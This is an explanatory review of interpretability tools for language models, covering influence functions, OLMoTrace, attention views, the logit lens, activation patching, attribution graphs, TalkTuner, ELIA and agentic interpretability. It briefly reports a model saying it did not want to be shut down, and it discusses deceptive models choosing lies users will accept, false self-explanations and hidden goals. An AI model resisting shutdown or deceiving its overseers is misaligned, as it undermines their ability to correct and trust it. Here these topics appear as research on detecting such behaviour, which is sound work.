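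Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. If a model has n training examples, removing example z changes its loss on a test case t by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z rises as each of the model's weights increases, and ∇L(t) lists the same rates for the test case. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the other training examples, which constrain some weights more than others. If the result is positive, removing z would make the prediction worse, so z was helpful.

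Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts the same number of missed payments for everyone. It learns from 100 past borrowers, who missed an average of 4, and its loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. One of the borrowers missed 10 payments, and a new applicant has missed 2. The gradients are 4 − 10 = −6 for the borrower and 4 − 2 = 2 for the applicant, and the formula gives

(1/100) × 2 × 1 × (−6) = −0.12

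Removing the borrower should therefore lower the loss on the applicant by 0.12. Retraining on the other 99 borrowers moves the prediction from 4 to 3.94 and lowers the loss from 2 to 1.88, which matches the estimate.

Koh and Liang found similarly good agreement for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also found that a photograph of a dog was among the training images that most helped one image network recognize a fish. A nearest-neighbour search for similar images would probably not have returned the dog photograph.

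H is too large to write down for a large language model. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would contain nearly 3 × 10²¹ numbers. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that treats parts of the network separately, and applied it to models of up to that size. They could not check the results by retraining the large models. For neural networks, the formula also estimates how the finished model would shift if the example counted for less, with a penalty for moving far from its current state. This is slightly different from the original question of what would have happened if training had never included the example.

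The training passages that most influenced a larger model's output tended to share its theme, while those that most influenced a smaller model's output were more likely to share only a few words with it. In one example, a model answered that it did not want to be shut down. The influential passages for the smallest model included some that shared phrases with this answer but had little connection to its meaning, while those for the largest model were related to its subject. Passages in one language could also influence output in another. But a passage's influence dropped almost to zero when it contained the completion's phrase before the prompt's, instead of after it.

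### Finding the words is not finding the cause

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, answers a simpler question. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public, and searches trillions of tokens within seconds. After a model has written a response, the program does the following:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training text.
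2. It keeps the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, which favours long stretches and rare words.
3. It retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the response as a whole.

OLMoTrace highlights the stretches of a model's output that match its training data, and the user can click on one to read the documents it appears in. The match is certain, unlike an influence estimate. This helps someone who suspects that a striking sentence isn't original, or who wants to read a claim in context. But the document may be wrong about the claim too. Its presence in the training data also doesn't show that the model's answer came from it, and the OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the documents as causes of the output.

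Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage in another language can influence an output without sharing any of its words. They also found that a passage can share many words with the output but have almost no influence if its phrases are in the wrong order. Even a document that contains the exact text of an output can have little influence if many other documents contain it too. If a slogan appears in 10,000 training documents, OLMoTrace can display several of them, but removing any one would barely change the model. Removing all 10,000 might stop it from producing the slogan.

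The two methods can be combined. Estimating the influence of every training passage takes too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues sometimes used word overlap to narrow down the candidates first. But word overlap can miss relevant passages, such as translations, so for some searches they instead estimated influence across a large sample of the training text.

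## Interactive inspection of language models, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, researchers have built interactive tools for following how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. Passages of text can show when a feature is active, but they don't show this process. The first tools displayed attention, the part of the model that moves information between words. At each layer, attention mixes information from other words into the model's activations for a word. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much comes from each.

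BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, draws lines between the words of a sentence, with darker lines for higher attention weights. exBERT followed later that year. Two of its three creators, Hendrik Strobelt and Sebastian Gehrmann, had built LSTMVis, and exBERT works in a similar way. The user selects a word, and the program searches a text collection for words that the model represents similarly. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (2020) shows attention as one of several linked views. Users can also edit a sentence, run the model again and compare the results. Gehrmann worked on this tool too, as did James Wexler, who had led work on the What-If Tool.

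In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed the idea that a dark line in an attention visualization suggests one word mattered to another. They found that very different attention weights often led to nearly the same prediction. For example, if two words both carry the value 2, their weighted sum is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding other weights that work doesn't make the original ones misleading. Attention weights show where information comes from, but not whether it affects the output. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) write in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* that the dispute helped push researchers toward methods that change something inside the model.

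### Reading an unfinished prediction

Reading a model's activations is useful before changing them. In this section, a state means the list of activations for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every token that could come next. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to states from earlier layers. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the model scores "Paris" by the first and "France" by the second. A state of (1, 3) halfway through the model would give "France" the higher score, and a final state of (5, 2) would give it to "Paris".

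*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that lets people without a background in machine learning use the logit lens on large models. The page shows a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and each cell contains the highest-scoring word. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the state for "Tower" at layer 20 of a 70-billion-weight model.

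Before designing the page, the team ran a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students. One student looked for gender stereotypes with a prompt that paired "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several states, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". That caution was justified because later layers can overwrite a word without using it. Several participants asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

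### Copying a state between prompts

Activation patching is such a test. It compares two prompts that differ as little as possible, and it takes three runs:

1. The program runs the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which leads to "Paris", and saves the states.
2. It runs the same prompt with "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower", which leads to "Rome".
3. It runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one of its states with the corresponding state from the first run.

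In PatchLens, the user drags a cell from one grid to the other. When the user drops the layer-20 state for "Tower" onto the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum", the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so that state carried enough information to change the city in this prompt. The result doesn't show that the information exists only there, or that the same layer would matter for another pair of landmarks.

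An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model predicts the next word from the state of the last token, "of", which collects information from earlier tokens layer by layer. If the user patches "Colosseum" in a layer after "of" has collected "Rome", the answer stays the same. Researchers therefore repeat the test across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time, and Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that a beginner may be unable to tell an informative failure from a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

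### Attribution graphs for language models

Each state contains many pieces of information, and patching moves them all at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs that show how individual features of a language model lead from a prompt to the next word. The team at Anthropic included Shan Carter and Chris Olah from the activation atlas project. The graphs resemble Summit's attribution graphs, but each explains one output for one prompt, while Summit combined all the photographs of a class.

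Besides attention, most layers of a language model have a block of units that processes each token separately. These blocks are hard to interpret, so the team replaces them before drawing a graph:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one.
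2. They substitute the features for the blocks. With up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original for half of a varied set of prompts.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add error terms that supply whatever the features missed, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The substitute then reproduces the original output exactly.
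4. They draw a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output, and connect the nodes that influence one another.

The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features. If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to a third feature, for a total of 1. These contributions add up exactly because the attention weights are fixed, whereas the attributions in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* were estimates. However, the sums are exact for the substitute model, which may reach the same output as the original through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to an approximation that matches a curve at one point and may diverge elsewhere.

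Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes the nodes and connections that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, so the team built an interface where a researcher can click on a node to see its text examples and connections, then follow a path through the graph.

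In the last simplification, the researchers group features by hand. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merged them into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also found labels written by people generally more reliable than automatic ones. The finished diagram is easy to follow. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for their initials, and these lead to "DAG". But someone else might group the same features differently, so the diagram's clarity is not evidence that it is correct.

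### Checking a graph by intervention

To test a graph, the team changes features in the original model and checks whether the effects match the graph's connections. For example, when they reversed the activations of the "Digital" group, the features for the letter D weakened, as expected from the graph.

Another test used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, one path works out the last digit of the answer and others estimate its size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit was wrong but the approximate size was still right, which is good evidence that the paths are separate. The team warns against reading much into the exact numbers. The 8 could be the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

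Two of the team's choices made these checks less demanding. In the acronym example, they suppressed each group in the range of layers where doing so affected the output most. They also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, as they had when drawing the graph. In the graph, "National" has very little influence on "DAG", and the team suspects that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention. With attention fixed, the checks can expose a false connection but can't detect an influence of that kind.

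In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had developed it as Anthropic fellows. According to its description, the library displays graphs in the same interface as the original research. Visitors to Neuronpedia could also generate graphs for their own prompts (Lin 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*) and later intervene on features (Lin 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Readers who doubt a diagram can therefore test it on a prompt that its creators never tried, if they can think of a suitable one. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations replicated and extended the method. The site later added graphs that also trace attention.

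### A dashboard of the chatbot's user model

Chatbot users may want to know what the chatbot has inferred about them, even though most will never look at an attribution graph. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which displays those inferences beside the conversation and lets the user change them. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on TensorFlow Playground and TCAV, led the project.

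The team had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes, which convert a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations into the probability that the user has a given attribute. On new conversations generated the same way, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

The program changes what the chatbot has inferred by adding a direction to the chatbot's states in ten layers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its states toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. They tested 30 questions for each attribute and got two answers to each question by shifting the states in opposite directions. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings at least 93% of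 the time.

Nineteen people then asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a dashboard without controls for another, and a dashboard with controls for a third. They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. But they filled out questionnaires only after the plain chatbot and the full dashboard, so their ratings don't show whether they valued the display or the controls.

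Nearly half of the participants found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three got more detailed answers with their gender set to male. These examples are useful leads for investigating bias, but they don't measure it, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance. The controls also set an attribute to complete certainty, which might exaggerate the differences users would normally see.

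After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. A program that always guessed "adult woman with a college education" would have been right at least 82% of the time. All 19 participants had degrees, and at least 17 were in the same age category, 18 to 64. Changing the states changed the answers, which is better evidence for the probes.

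An explanation of the chatbot also shouldn't be judged by how accurately it describes the user. One man's dashboard wrongly showed him as female, but this correctly explained why the chatbot was recommending dresses. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred their details. That makes sense for advice about clothes, but a chatbot can infer a user's age correctly and still give her a bad exercise plan.

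### Do such tools help non-experts?

Eidt and Feldhus built ELIA, a web application that combines attribution heatmaps, a map of the kinds of task a model recognizes, and attribution graphs. A second model, which accepts images, writes an explanation of each display. It then splits its text into separate claims, which the program checks against the underlying data. Of 667 claims, 628 (94%) passed. But for claims that don't concern numbers, the program relied on the model that had written them to check them. It once accepted a statement about the early layers because the statement matched "a well-established general principle". Text copied from a textbook could pass that check without describing the prompt.

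Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Average scores were 95% for those with the least experience of language models, 98% for those with some experience, and 100% for the most experienced. The correlation between experience and score, 0.30, was not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that ELIA therefore lowered the barriers to understanding.

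The result doesn't support this. With 18 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might have made no difference or a large one. Detecting a true correlation of 0.30 four times out of five would take about 85 people. The questions were also too easy to reveal much difference, since the least experienced students missed less than half a question out of nine on average. Even if experience made no difference, we couldn't tell whether the explanations were the reason, because no group used ELIA without them. Participants also often asked the facilitator for help.

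Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how GPT-2's parts work. Minsuk Kahng, who had led the work on ActiVis, and Duen Horng Chau, who had worked on Summit, helped create Transformer Explainer. The study randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to one of the two tools. Both groups explored their tool and then took the same test.

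| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding (of 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (of 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble with the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

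PatchLens users averaged 1.22 fewer correct answers on the test than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The comparison is therefore inconclusive. PatchLens could have taught a good deal less than Transformer Explainer, but probably not much more. Part of the gap may come from a question that used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial didn't teach. Without that question, the gap is 0.91. The study had no test beforehand and no group without a tool, so it doesn't show how much people learned from either tool. PatchLens users rated their understanding at least as highly as the other group did, despite scoring lower, but neither difference was significant.

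The largest difference was in how many people wrote their own prompts. PatchLens users often adapted the tutorial's examples. One example referred to a favourite colour from an earlier conversation to show that the model has access only to the current prompt. One participant tried the same with a favourite kind of pet and with a mother's name. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kinds of question to ask. This is plausible, but the tutorial also suggested writing a prompt in every unit, so people may have been following instructions. Replacing a colour with a pet will also usually confirm the lesson, so these prompts were unlikely to expose a misunderstanding.

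Learning how a model works may not change how people use it. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and on its limits led people to ignore more correct recommendations without accepting fewer wrong ones. They also cite a 2026 study in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses.

### Letting the model explain itself

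Users of all these tools have to decide what to look at. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the language model guide them. In agentic interpretability, a model holds an extended conversation with a person, tracks what she does and doesn't understand, and takes the initiative in helping her understand the model itself. TalkToModel also used conversation, but it explained a separate classifier and waited for the user's questions. Kim had earlier developed the Bayesian Case Model and TCAV.

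Kim and colleagues describe a hypothetical chess-playing language model that teaches a strategy no human player knows. It works out what a player already understands, sets puzzles slightly beyond that level, and adjusts its explanations to the player's mistakes. In principle, this could address a weakness of sliders, because a good teacher who noticed that the loan applicant was thinking only about income would ask her to predict the effect of one fewer missed payment.

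One objection is that the model may mislead the user. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. This can happen without deception, because a model may have little information about its own workings. If the model is deceptive, tracking the user's beliefs would also help it choose a lie the user will accept. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their interactive approach may be unsuitable for a model that deceives successfully. For high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals, they recommend methods that examine the model's internals, but they argue that their approach is still worth developing while most models remain largely cooperative.

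They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations. Suppose researchers suppress the features for Michael Jordan, and the model stops answering "basketball" when asked which sport he plays. If it then explains its new answer by referring to Jordan's career, the explanation conflicts with the change the researchers made. This would show that the explanation is unreliable, but not that the model is lying, because an honest model might not be able to detect the change. A correct explanation would also prove little if the model could have guessed it from its new answer.

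Testing the person is a better safeguard than judging the conversation. Kim and colleagues propose forward simulation, in which the person predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. A persuasive but false explanation should lower her score, unless the model behaves differently outside the test. Her feeling that she understands the model would be much weaker evidence.

Such tests are expensive and hard to repeat, because every conversation takes a different course. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using language models in place of people while developing a method. But a language model may learn from an explanation that would confuse a person. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) has a similar name but instead aims to build statistical models that language models can read easily. Language models also take its interpretability tests, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well the results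 reflect what people would understand.
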